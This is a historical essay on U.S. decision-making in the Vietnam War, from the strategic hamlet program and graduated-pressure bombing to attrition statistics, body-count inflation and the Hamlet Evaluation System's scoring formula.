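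Diem had his own reasons for supporting the strategic hamlets. He needed American money but feared looking like a puppet, and a program run by his own officials let him take the aid without American supervision. It also extended his family's control over the countryside. Americans could see the fences, guards and identity checks as protection for the villagers, while Nhu saw them as a way to supervise the villagers, so both could report progress.

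### "Great progress"

By the summer of 1963 Diem was also fighting Buddhist protesters in the cities. In September Kennedy sent a Marine general, Victor Krulak, and a diplomat, Joseph Mendenhall, to assess the war. Krulak reported that the military effort was going well, but Mendenhall reported that the government was losing politically. Kennedy asked whether they had visited the same country, and then sent McNamara and Taylor.

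McNamara and Taylor reported on October 2 that the military campaign "has made great progress". They recommended withdrawing 1,000 Americans by the end of the year and thought most of the rest could leave by the end of 1965. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)*, Taylor told Diem that security in the hamlets proved the "basic soundness" of the program, and that he had begun to doubt its success only after the political troubles started in May.

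McNamara may have been less confident than he sounded. *The Fall of 1963*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that his reputation for optimism rests largely on his public statements, and points out that the trip report described the hamlets and civil programs as lagging. Saigon's programs had spread too thin, and he wanted to consolidate them. This does more for his reputation for judgment than for candor, since the public heard a date for finishing the job. The Pentagon Papers' *Phased Withdrawal of U.S. Forces in Vietnam, 1962-64* calls the troop withdrawal that followed an "accounting exercise".

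A month later the generals overthrew Diem and killed him and Nhu, and the program ended. People who wanted to leave the hamlets walked out, and the Viet Cong overran others, some of which did not resist. When officials checked the 8,600 hamlets that the old government had listed as complete, they judged that only about a fifth met the minimum standard. In Long An, a province just south of Saigon, the senior American official told the journalist Stanley Karnow that three quarters of some two hundred hamlets had been destroyed since the summer, some by the Viet Cong and others by their own residents.

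McNamara went back to Vietnam in December and told Johnson that the countryside had been deteriorating since July. He blamed "undue dependence on distorted Vietnamese reporting" for the failure to see this sooner. He was right, but the Americans had paid for the program and published its totals, and their own officials had questioned the numbers a year earlier.

### Reform or control

Several historians take Diem's talk of reform seriously. In a 1962 speech, he called the strategic hamlet "the point of impact of a political and social revolution" (quoted in Packard, *Counterinsurgency at the 'rice roots' level*, 2019). Philip Catton's *Diem's Final Failure* (2002) and Edward Miller's *Misalliance* (2013) portray Diem and his brother Nhu as modernizers with their own plan, who wanted self-reliant villages and distrusted American aid because it bred dependence. On this reading, Taylor was wrong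 to call Diem old-fashioned, and the allies fell out over rival ideas of progress.

Others, including Mark Moyar in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), have argued that the hamlets were working until the coup. According to EncycloSearch, William Colby, who ran the CIA's Saigon station in the early 1960s, pointed out that even Wilfred Burchett, a journalist sympathetic to the communists, had conceded that the government had the better of 1962. The hamlets probably did hurt the Viet Cong for a time by cutting them off from food and recruits. But the program could also anger the people it enclosed, and how quickly residents left counts against Moyar's argument.

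Michael Latham's *Modernization as Ideology* (2000) makes the harshest case, arguing that development theory let Americans describe forced removal and surveillance as help, much as earlier empires had done. Land policy supports this argument. The Viet Minh had given many tenants land during the war with France, but Diem's 1956 law let landlords keep 100 hectares each, and many peasants had to pay rent again. The strategic hamlets did little to change this. Diem may have believed what he said about revolution, but in practice the program mostly controlled villagers. They often had to build the defenses without pay, and some waited in vain for compensation.

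Most Americans blamed the failure of the strategic hamlet program on hasty expansion. The Pentagon Papers agree that haste did damage, but conclude that the program was probably flawed from the start because it alienated the people whose loyalty it was meant to win. They judge the wider theory of counterinsurgency "case not proved", since nobody had carried out all the steps. They also show that Diem's government made most of the decisions about where and how fast to build. American officials were therefore not solely responsible for the failure, though they had chosen to back the program.

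### The Mekong offer

American officials still believed in development after the strategic hamlet program ended. On April 7, 1965, five weeks into the sustained bombing of the North, Johnson spoke at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He offered "unconditional discussions" and said he would ask Congress for a billion dollars to develop Southeast Asia. The plan centered on the Mekong River, which he said could supply food, water and power on a far larger scale than the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal agency that had dammed rivers and brought electricity to the rural South. He said North Vietnam could join the work once there was peace. Johnson chose Eugene Black, a former president of the World Bank, to lead the American effort.

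Johnson seems to have meant the offer. As a young congressman he had brought electricity to the Texas hill country and seen what it did for farm families. His aide Bill Moyers recalled him saying after the speech that "old Ho" could not turn it down. A senator from a poor state might well have traded his vote for a dam, and Johnson had spent much of his life making such deals. He had the experience of elections that Rayburn thought the advisers lacked, but it misled him here as badly as theory had misled Rostow.

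North Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Van Dong, replied within a day with four points: the Americans must leave, neither half of Vietnam could join a military alliance or host foreign troops, the South must settle its affairs according to the program of the Viet Cong's political front, and the Vietnamese would reunite their country without outside interference. None of the points concerned money, and North Vietnamese commentators dismissed the billion dollars as a bribe. Ho's government also wanted dams and factories, but in a country it had united itself.

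## Graduated pressure and the bombing of North Vietnam

In April 1965, two days after he answered Johnson's Mekong speech, Pham Van Dong dismissed its offer as a "carrot" to go with the "stick" of aggression. He understood the policy correctly. American planes had been bombing the North since February, and Johnson's advisers wanted Ho's government to weigh the harm of continuing the war against the rewards of ending it. They used graduated pressure, raising the force in small steps so that fear of the next step would persuade Hanoi to give way.

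### Schelling and McNaughton

Much of the theory came from Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and RAND consultant. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described limited war as a kind of bargaining in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces modern research on coercion to Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In that book, Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from hurting an opponent until he gives it up. He thought the prospect of future pain gave more leverage than pain already suffered, so "the power to hurt is most successful when it is held in reserve".

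Schelling used the word compellence for pressure that makes an opponent do something, such as withdraw his troops. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, he thought coercion required a dispute that left room for a bargain, and defiance had to hurt the opponent clearly more than it helped him. The opponent also had to believe both the threat and the promise of relief, and he needed a deadline. American policy in 1965 met these conditions badly. Washington set no deadline, and it wanted Hanoi to abandon the southern rebellion while the United States went on supporting Saigon, which left little to bargain over.

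Historians disagree about Schelling's part in the bombing. In History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, the journalist Fred Kaplan credits him with a "crucial role" in the strategy. But in Kaplan's fuller account, Schelling also had doubts. McNaughton, an old friend, asked him what bombing could make Hanoi stop doing that the Americans could see stop and that Hanoi could not simply resume after the bombing ended. Neither man could think of an answer. Schelling advised that a bombing campaign should last no more than three weeks, because it would succeed by then or not at all. His biographer Robert Dodge disputes Kaplan's version, and Schelling denied that his theories had directly influenced policy. McNaughton probably learned from Schelling to think of bombs as messages, but he did not follow the advice about three weeks, if he heard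 it.

In November 1964 McNaughton helped a group of officials under William Bundy draft three options for Johnson. He could carry on as before with occasional reprisals, bomb hard and fast, or choose what McNaughton called "progressive squeeze-and-talk". This last option would let the United States speed up, slow down or stop at any point, which appealed to men who feared both defeat and war with China. Johnson had asked the group how to expand the war, so its members did not have to decide whether he should.

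### When refusal looks like a reason to go on

The theory holds that an opponent gives in when the harm he expects from going on outweighs the value he puts on his goal. The coercer controls the harm but has to guess how much the opponent values the goal.

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, a united Vietnam is worth 500 to Hanoi, but American planners think it is worth 50. Each step of bombing adds 20 to the harm Hanoi expects. The third step brings the harm to 60, so the planners expect Hanoi to yield, but it refuses. They raise their estimate only to 70, a little more than Hanoi has already shown it will bear, so they expect a fourth step, which would bring the harm to 80, to be enough.

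| Step | Cost Hanoi expects | Planners' estimate of the goal's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 500 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 500 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 500 |
| 15 | 300 | 290 | 500 |

The planners always estimate that one more step will succeed, but Hanoi would not yield until the twenty-sixth step, when the total harm reached 520. If fear of China stops the planners at the fifteenth step, they will fail, and they will learn this only after taking every step they are willing to take. They can also explain a refusal by saying that Hanoi does not believe the threat, which gives them a reason to take another step. To stop, they would have to conclude that no harm they could inflict would outweigh Hanoi's desire for its goal.

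Rostow argued in early 1964 that North Vietnam would be vulnerable to limited pressure because it now had factories it would not want to lose and feared becoming dependent on China. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a group from five agencies that tested this idea and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), doubted it from the start. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* reports that in the group's war game the Army chief of staff said he would not give way if he were in Hanoi's place. The group reported in March 1964 that bombing would probably not make Hanoi call off the war. It also warned that failure after bombing could do more harm than failure without it, because the United States would have committed itself more deeply.

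McNaughton also had evidence of how much the enemy wanted to win from RAND researchers, who had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. They told him that the insurgents were disciplined, highly motivated and convinced that they were expelling another colonial power. In the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, recalled him replying that if this was true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side; he nevertheless continued planning the bombing.

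### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon's Joint Staff tested the strategy in two war games in 1964. The first, SIGMA I, ran from April 6 to 9, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). It had three teams of about fifteen people, mostly working-level officials and officers. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Each team wrote messages describing its military and political moves. A control group of experts then judged the results and described the new situation for the next round of moves.

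In the war game, the Blue team bombed North Vietnam, and the Red team responded by sending more soldiers south. Blue then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China as in Korea, and a retreat that would damage American prestige. According to *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), a CIA officer later complained of the "facile assumptions" behind the plan. Many participants had assumed that air attacks would weaken the North's ability to support the war and persuade its leaders to call off the Viet Cong.

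Much more senior men played SIGMA II in September. They included McGeorge and William Bundy, McNaughton, McNamara's deputy Cyrus Vance, the CIA director John McCone, and two generals, Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. At one point the control group told them that Hanoi had shown no sign of halting its offensive after their air strikes and that Viet Cong attacks had increased. In the game, American Marines landed at Da Nang on February 26, 1965, ten days before real Marines did.

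The historian and retired general H. R. McMaster has written that the SIGMA games ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 American troops in the South. These figures were probably projections, since a game usually covered two to four months of imaginary time. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who studies war games, also warned in a Hoover Institution report (2024) against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. The games' repeated result is better evidence than any match with the war's actual timeline. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, found that from 1962 to 1967, with different players and scenarios, Blue kept trying to bomb its way to a settlement and kept failing. The Red team of 1962 explained that it had played to win "even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing.

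Several players dismissed the results. Bundy found them "too harsh". LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power. According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara objected that they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. But whether people would surrender under bombing depended largely on their emotions. Ball cited the first game in his warnings to Rusk. McCone also lost some confidence in the plan, though by April 1965 he was arguing for heavier strikes.

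Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson. Schneider suspects that the games also helped to keep the generals busy. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for officials who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before the November election. Schneider's explanation fits the timing of the first game better than it fits the second game, which took up the time of some of the busiest men in Washington.

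CIA analysts reached the same view without a game. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Ford, a former CIA officer, concludes that the analysts continually doubted whether more military pressure alone could win the war.

### Bundy's memorandum of February 7, 1965

Johnson sent McGeorge Bundy to South Vietnam for the first time in early February 1965. While he was there, the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. Bundy joined the other advisers in recommending an immediate air strike, flew home and gave Johnson a memorandum late that evening.

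In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, Bundy wrote, "Without new U.S. action defeat appears inevitable", and he expected it within about a year. He rejected negotiation, which he said would mean "surrender on the installment plan", and recommended a policy of "graduated and continuing reprisal", with the attack at Pleiku as its "practicable point of departure". Earlier drafts of the plan are dated February 6 and 7, and the Viet Cong attacked in the early hours of the 7th, Saigon time. Bundy's party may therefore have begun writing the reprisal policy before the attack that justified it.

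A few lines later, in the "first team" passage, Bundy told Johnson that the American mission consisted of "outstanding men" and that policy inside Vietnam was "mainly right and well directed". He added that none of the criticisms from reformers in the government or the press was of major importance and that many were "flatly wrong". Since he had just written that this mission was about to lose the war, he had to find the fault elsewhere, and he blamed a widespread belief that the United States lacked the will to stay the course. Bombing could correct that belief but do little about corrupt officials or unpopular landlords.

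His own observations pointed to other causes. He reported that the Viet Cong had "accepted extraordinary losses" and kept fighting, which suggested that they would not yield to moderate pain. He also noticed a deep yearning among young and poor Vietnamese for a better social order, but admitted that his party had perceived this only toward the end of the visit, and he made "no present recommendations" about it.

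The plan was in an annex. Attacks on the North would rise and fall with Viet Cong violence in the South, so that Hanoi could always see both the prospect of relief and "a prospect of worse to come". In *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, Bundy (1965) explained that he wanted first to change the mood in the South, by giving the South Vietnamese hope and discouraging the Viet Cong. Changing Hanoi's mind was the longer-range aim.

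Bundy put the chance of success "somewhere between 25% and 75%" and said he could not estimate it accurately. This was more candid than anything the administration was telling the public. He wrote that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it". He argued that it would weaken the charge "that we did not do all that we could have done" and suggest heavier consequences for anyone who tried guerrilla war elsewhere.

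Bundy claimed that trying the policy was worth the cost even if it failed. If so, it was worth adopting even with no chance of success, so the odds he gave Johnson did not matter, and later evidence that the odds were worse would not matter either. His rule for adjusting the bombing similarly kept evidence from counting against the policy. Fewer Viet Cong attacks would mean that the reprisals were working, and more attacks would be a reason for more reprisals. Even if South Vietnam collapsed, the bombing would have shown that the United States had tried to prevent it.

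Bundy undercut part of this case in the same paragraph by conceding that America's ability to deter guerrilla wars would be "gravely weakened if there is a failure for any reason in Vietnam". This contradicted his claim that the policy would strengthen deterrence even if it failed. That left only the benefit to America's reputation from having tried. His case also depended on American losses staying near his estimate, which allowed for many lost aircraft but not for a ground war. A month later the Marines landed at Da Nang to guard the air base.

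In a 1964 memorandum, McNaughton compared the United States to a good doctor who has done all he can for a dying patient. It can be sensible to try a treatment with poor odds, but a good doctor also decides what result would make him stop. McNaughton did not say what result would make the United States stop.

### Rolling Thunder

The change from reprisal to a bombing campaign took about a month, and officials tried to make it hard to notice. They had presented the August 1964 strikes as a one-time response to an attack on American ships. After Pleiku, they linked new strikes to a wider pattern of northern aggression. When the Viet Cong killed more Americans at Qui Nhon on February 10, the White House described its response as an answer to "continued acts of aggression" in general. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, the Pentagon Papers volume on these months, calls this a conscious decision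 to broaden the idea of reprisal "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible".

Johnson approved sustained bombing on February 13 but avoided announcing it. In a second *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, dated February 16, Bundy (1965) called the program a "major watershed decision". He reported that McNamara "simply has to know what the policy is" so that he could give orders, and suggested a clear decision inside the government with as little public noise as possible. A coup attempt in Saigon and then bad weather delayed the first raid of the new campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, until March 2.

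The men who chose gradual bombing had little faith in it. The Joint Chiefs wanted much heavier attacks and were confident these would break Hanoi's will. Most civilian officials preferred mild attacks but tended to doubt they would have much effect. In one assessment, they gave such action "some faint hope" of really improving the situation. The policy's supporters also had different aims. Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, wanted to force the North to stop intervening, while Bundy was thinking mainly of morale in the South.

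In March the planners changed the purpose of the bombing again, this time to interdiction, which meant attacking the roads, railways and bridges that carried men and supplies south. On April 20, at a conference in Honolulu, McNamara, Taylor and the commanders agreed to keep the bombing at about its existing level while more American troops went to the South. They also agreed to spare the most valuable targets around Hanoi, so as not to "kill the hostage". The phrase is close to Schelling's thinking, since a coercer loses his leverage once he has destroyed what he threatens. But their new strategy, breaking the enemy's will "by denying them victory", depended on ground fighting.

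Johnson stopped the bombing on May 13 to test Hanoi's reaction. The North Vietnamese ambassador in Moscow refused to accept the American message, and the bombing resumed within a week. The Pentagon's historians thought Johnson had intended the pause more to clear the way for heavier bombing than to invite a concession. They had no access to Hanoi's files, but judged that the bombing so far had seemed to "stiffen rather than soften Hanoi's backbone". They also judged that the American terms amounted to a demand for surrender.

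The campaign then grew for three years. According to other volumes of the Pentagon Papers, American planes flew about 55,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against the North in 1965 and dropped 33,000 tons of bombs. In 1966 they flew 148,000 and dropped 128,000 tons. Losses rose from 171 aircraft to 318. The CIA calculated that the United States spent $6.60 to do one dollar's worth of damage in 1965 and $9.60 in 1966. By the time Johnson ended Rolling Thunder in the autumn of 1968, the Air Force, Navy and Marines had flown about 306,000 attack sorties and lost more than 900 aircraft. Published totals for the bombs dropped range from about 640,000 to 860,000 tons. Most American estimates of civilian deaths fall between 30,000 and 52,000.

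In April 1966, McNamara asked for an outside study of the bombing. At the end of June he finally let the Air Force and Navy attack the North's main fuel depots. The Joint Chiefs expected the attacks to hurt the North badly. The planes destroyed most of the large tanks, but the North Vietnamese had already scattered drums of fuel around the country, and supplies kept moving south. That summer forty-seven scientists met to carry out the study under JASON, a program through which academic scientists advised the Pentagon. They had access to secret intelligence and briefings from officials.

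The JASON scientists reported at the end of August that, as of July, the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with few industrial targets. Its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and the forces in the South needed only a small flow of supplies from outside. The scientists doubted that heavier bombing would change this. They also criticized the original forecasts, which were based on an unexplained assumption that damage would weaken the North's will.

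This test of the policy influenced McNamara more than any other, perhaps because scientists conducted it and used numbers. In October he advised Johnson to hold the bombing steady and to block infiltration with a barrier of mines and electronic sensors, which the JASON group had proposed as an alternative to bombing. Johnson let the barrier go ahead but widened the bombing again in 1967.

### Would heavier bombing have worked?

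The Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed the failure on gradual escalation. On March 15, 1965, they reminded McNamara that they had already proposed a program to "destroy the will and capabilities" of the North to support the rebellions in South Vietnam and Laos (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1965). They believed that gradual bombing gave Hanoi time to disperse its supplies, move people out of the cities and build air defenses with Soviet help, and that it made the Americans look afraid. The historian Mark Moyar agrees, arguing that Hanoi took the limited strikes of August 1964 as a sign of weakness and stepped up its war.

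Moyar points out that the SIGMA players mostly tested graduated pressure, so their results provide little evidence about a sudden, heavy attack. He thinks the closest historical test came in 1972, when President Nixon bombed the North much harder and Hanoi signed a peace agreement soon afterwards. Clodfelter's dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War*, compares the air campaigns of 1965 to 1968 and 1972. He also found that their political effects differed greatly, and he thought that Johnson's controls had limited Rolling Thunder.

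But the war had changed by 1972. The North had invaded the South that spring with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than the guerrillas and light infantry of 1965. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, which reduced the risk of a wider war. He demanded less of Hanoi, too, since the 1973 agreement let northern troops stay in the South, whereas in 1965 the United States had wanted Hanoi to give up the war there altogether. The theory of coercion itself predicts that a smaller demand takes less pain to enforce.

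A sudden attack in 1965 would have helped only if it could have made Hanoi give in where gradual bombing did not, without bringing China into the war. No one has shown that it could have. By August 1967, Johnson had authorized strikes on 302 of the 359 fixed targets that the Chiefs had recommended, according to McNamara's testimony to a Senate committee, but Hanoi was still sending men south. The Chiefs had a stronger case about the danger to their own pilots, who by then faced missiles and radar-guided guns that North Vietnam had largely lacked when the campaign began.

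## Measuring progress: attrition, body counts and hamlet scores

By the summer of 1965 Johnson's advisers expected to win mainly on the ground, and they needed a way to tell whether they were winning. Unlike most earlier wars, the war in South Vietnam had no front line that a general could follow on a map, and American troops sometimes fought hard for a hill and left it a few days later. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, relied on attrition, which meant killing or disabling enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Officials in Saigon and Washington tracked his progress through statistics, which McNamara had used very successfully at Ford and in managing the Pentagon's budget.

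### Systems analysis

McNamara's main tool in the Pentagon was systems analysis, the comparison of policy options by their measured costs and effects. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes how analysts from places like RAND came to the Pentagon to make its decisions more rational and became known as the "Whiz Kids". Their leader was Alain Enthoven, an economist who had joined RAND in 1956. He became assistant secretary of defense for systems analysis in July 1965, according to his *Oral History Transcript* (1968).

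The analysts began by asking what a weapon was for. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven's later book explains that McNamara judged the United States could deter a Soviet attack if it was sure it could destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The percentages were a judgment, but they allowed his staff to work out how many missiles and bombers he needed and which mix was cheapest. In a budget memo, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, Pentagon officials proposed replacing 425 older bombers with 210 new ones. This would cost about $400 million more over five years than the approved plan, but about $200 million less than keeping the old B-52s, which would have required $600 million of modifications.

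The method suited this kind of choice because the goal was fixed and most of the costs were known. The Soviet Union could respond by building more weapons, but that took years, so the analysts had time to redo their calculations. They had far less time in Vietnam, where Viet Cong commanders could respond to an American operation within hours.

### The crossover point

Attrition depends on a simple sum:

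*change in enemy strength = recruits in the South + infiltration from the North − losses*

Enemy losses included deserters, prisoners and the badly wounded as well as the dead. Officials called the moment when these losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". They expected that the enemy's army would then shrink and that Hanoi would eventually have to stop fighting or negotiate.

Johnson's officials disagreed about how close they were to the crossover point, at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. McNamara (1966), in *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, told the president in October that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He thought the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year but could more than replace them. Robert Komer, the White House official in charge of pacification (the effort to bring villages under Saigon's control),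 was more hopeful. According to the Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, he suspected that the United States had already reached the crossover point. In a forecast printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume IV, Vietnam, 1966*, he expected that during 1967 rising enemy losses, weaker recruiting and more defections would increasingly offset infiltration.

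In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for at least 84,000 more troops, and ideally about 202,000. Enthoven's staff calculated what the extra troops would achieve. Westmoreland's headquarters and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The analysts compared this number with two forecasts of weekly enemy losses, one based on the very heavy fighting of early 1967 and the other on the average for 1966.

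| American force | Enemy losses at the early 1967 rate | Net change | Enemy losses at the 1966 rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved force, about 480,000 | 3,188 | +77 | 2,121 | +1,144 |
| 84,000 more | 3,404 | −139 | 2,265 | +1,000 |
| 202,000 more | 3,696 | −431 | 2,460 | +805 |

The net changes assume that the enemy replaced as many men as it could. In the best case, the larger reinforcement would have reduced the enemy by 431 men a week. Officials estimated that the enemy had about 100,000 regular soldiers and 180,000 irregulars, so at that rate the Americans would have needed more than twelve years to eliminate them. With losses at the 1966 average, the enemy could keep growing even if Johnson sent every soldier Westmoreland wanted.

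The calculation also treated infiltration as fixed, although Hanoi could increase it. Westmoreland told Johnson in April 1967 that the enemy had passed the crossover point everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy could add divisions too, and if so, where it would all end.

Nobody was sure how many enemies the Americans faced. In 1967 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued from captured documents that the true number might be about twice the official estimate. Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, who were poorly armed but planted many of the mines and traps that killed Americans. Westmoreland's headquarters wanted to leave them out of the total. His deputy, Creighton Abrams, worried in a cable that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. The CIA's leaders gave way, and the official estimate that November left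 the militia out. But the count of enemy dead still included some militia, so the Americans were subtracting the deaths of people they had never included in the total.

### Who started the fights

Enthoven's analysts had based their forecasts on the assumption that the enemy could not control its own losses. They did not believe this, and tested it by checking who started fights. They sorted detailed accounts of 56 fights in 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how the fight began. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the results. In 37 fights, or 66 percent, the enemy ambushed or attacked the Americans. In another seven, American troops ran into well-hidden positions whose defenders were expecting them. The Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit in only five.

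Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and writers of battle accounts tend to choose dramatic ones. But an Army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them. The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations. These were often too vague to use, but where the analysts could tell how enemy soldiers had died or been captured, 62 percent of the losses came from fights the enemy had sought.

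On May 4, 1967, Enthoven told McNamara that the size of the American force had little effect on enemy losses. Westmoreland's headquarters had admitted that the enemy could refuse to fight, and Enthoven was surprised that its planners had ignored this when they asked for more troops. One of Westmoreland's generals, William DePuy, had said in 1965 that the more often American sweeps succeeded, "the less often will the VC stand and fight". Enthoven's staff thought the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did, far below the 3,265 it could replace. Attrition could therefore succeed only if the enemy kept choosing to take losses it could not replace.

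In September 1968 the office used statistics to test whether the Americans controlled the pace of the war. If they did, enemy deaths should have risen in months with more American operations. The analysts compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968 and found little or no connection between enemy deaths and the number of large American and allied operations. Deaths on both sides rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks, which accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths.

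The Army Staff objected that the comparison was unfair, because an enemy attack was a single fight, while an American operation could last for weeks and include a dozen fights or none. It added that a side that used its initiative mainly to avoid battle was hardly dominating the battlefield. The analysts replied that this was true of a conventional war like Korea but not of a long guerrilla war, in which the weaker side only had to outlast the stronger. The Army was right that attacks and operations were not comparable measures. The Tet Offensive of early 1968 probably also strengthened the correlation, since attacks and deaths both rose sharply in those months. But Tet supported the analysts' main point, because enemy losses peaked when the enemy chose to attack.

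A few months after Tet, the Joint Chiefs largely conceded that the arithmetic of attrition was unfavorable. In *North Vietnam's Ability To Withstand Manpower Attrition* (1968), they told the director of the CIA that it "does not support a hope" of winning by attrition alone within two years. The enemy was then losing about 350,000 men a year, roughly twice what the analysts had thought it could replace, and the Chiefs still saw no sign that the losses were weakening Hanoi's determination. They did expect the losses to drive enemy units out of the populated areas and hurt recruiting. They were partly right, since the Viet Cong recruited fewer southerners after 1968, but North Vietnamese soldiers filled many of the gaps.

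### The body count

The figure for enemy losses depended heavily on the body count. After a fight, a platoon leader counted the enemy dead, or guessed if it was dark or the enemy had dragged bodies away, and radioed the number to his company. The company's total went up through battalion, brigade and division to Saigon, and then to Washington. Officers along the way could add estimates for artillery and air strikes. They had little reason to subtract anything, since a battalion commander often served only six months and the body count was one of the few results he could show. Some units also rewarded kills with leave.

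Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). Sixty-one percent of respondents said the body count was often inflated. By then they had retired or been promoted and could speak frankly, but they were also criticizing a system they had run themselves.

Inflation of the body count was most dangerous when soldiers killed civilians and counted them as enemy dead. The rules of engagement, which governed when troops could fire, were supposed to prevent this. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) reports that only 19 percent of Kinnard's generals said troops had followed the rules carefully before the public learned of the My Lai massacre in November 1969. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the charge that the body count encouraged troops to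 break the rules, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, is the clearest example of how body counts could mislead. Between December 1968 and May 1969 the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. Counting civilians as enemy dead made their deaths look like progress, though those deaths may well have helped the enemy recruit.

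The Pentagon Papers accept that the counts were too high but call the bias "reasonably consistent", so that the trend was still informative. Consistently inflated counts can show a trend, but they can't reliably show whether the war had reached the crossover point, at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. In the analysts' best case, the enemy lost 3,696 men a week and could replace 3,265. If officers had overstated the losses by about 13 percent, the enemy force was not shrinking.

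### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Officials also wanted to know how much of the countryside Saigon controlled. After receiving false reports about the strategic hamlet program, they no longer wanted to depend on Vietnamese province chiefs. In 1967 they introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At the end of the year, a month before the Tet Offensive, the system placed about two-thirds of the South's population in relatively secure areas. Westmoreland also wrote in his year-end report, quoted in the Pentagon Papers, that the enemy had lost control of large parts of the population.

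The grades were the advisers' personal impressions. Many advisers were overworked and had to judge dozens of hamlets, some of which they seldom saw. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that his colleagues passed the job to subordinates or rushed it, and raised the grades over time to show progress. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to replace the grades with a formula.

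The revised system, introduced in 1969, used 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. Advisers and their staff answered some of them monthly and others quarterly. They asked, for example, whether guerrillas were present, whether the local government collected taxes and whether children could go to primary school. Dell and Querubin reconstructed how a computer turned the answers into a grade:

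1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating all five grades as equally likely.
2. Each answer changed the odds by a method called Bayes's rule. If an answer was twice as common in D hamlets as in B hamlets, for instance, it doubled the odds of D against B.
3. The computer then calculated an average score for the group, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.
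4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade remained.

The formula looked objective, but it depended on how common each answer was in each kind of hamlet, which nobody had measured. The designers asked officers in the field to guess, telling them on the form that they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' guesses varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

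Rounding could also turn a tiny difference in score into a different grade. If a hamlet scored 4.7 on one group of questions and 4.49 on another, the computer rounded the scores to 5 and 4, which together made a B. A second score of 4.5 would have rounded to 5 and raised the grade to an A.

The grades were still more reliable than Donovan's complaints suggest. Dell and Querubin point out that the grades tended to fall during the early 1970s, which would be odd if every adviser was inflating them. Large changes in a hamlet's grade usually accompanied real changes in security. The historian Gregory Daddis thinks collecting the answers was less of a problem than officials' heavy reliance on the summary without asking what it meant for policy.

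### What bombing did to the hamlets

Air Force planners used the grades, along with other information, to decide where to bomb in South Vietnam. They tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would make bombing look harmful even if it worked. Dell and Querubin got around this problem, which is common in studies of war, by comparing hamlets on either side of the line between two grades. Hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.5 were practically the same, but the one with the lower score was more likely to be bombed, so comparing them comes close to a random experiment.

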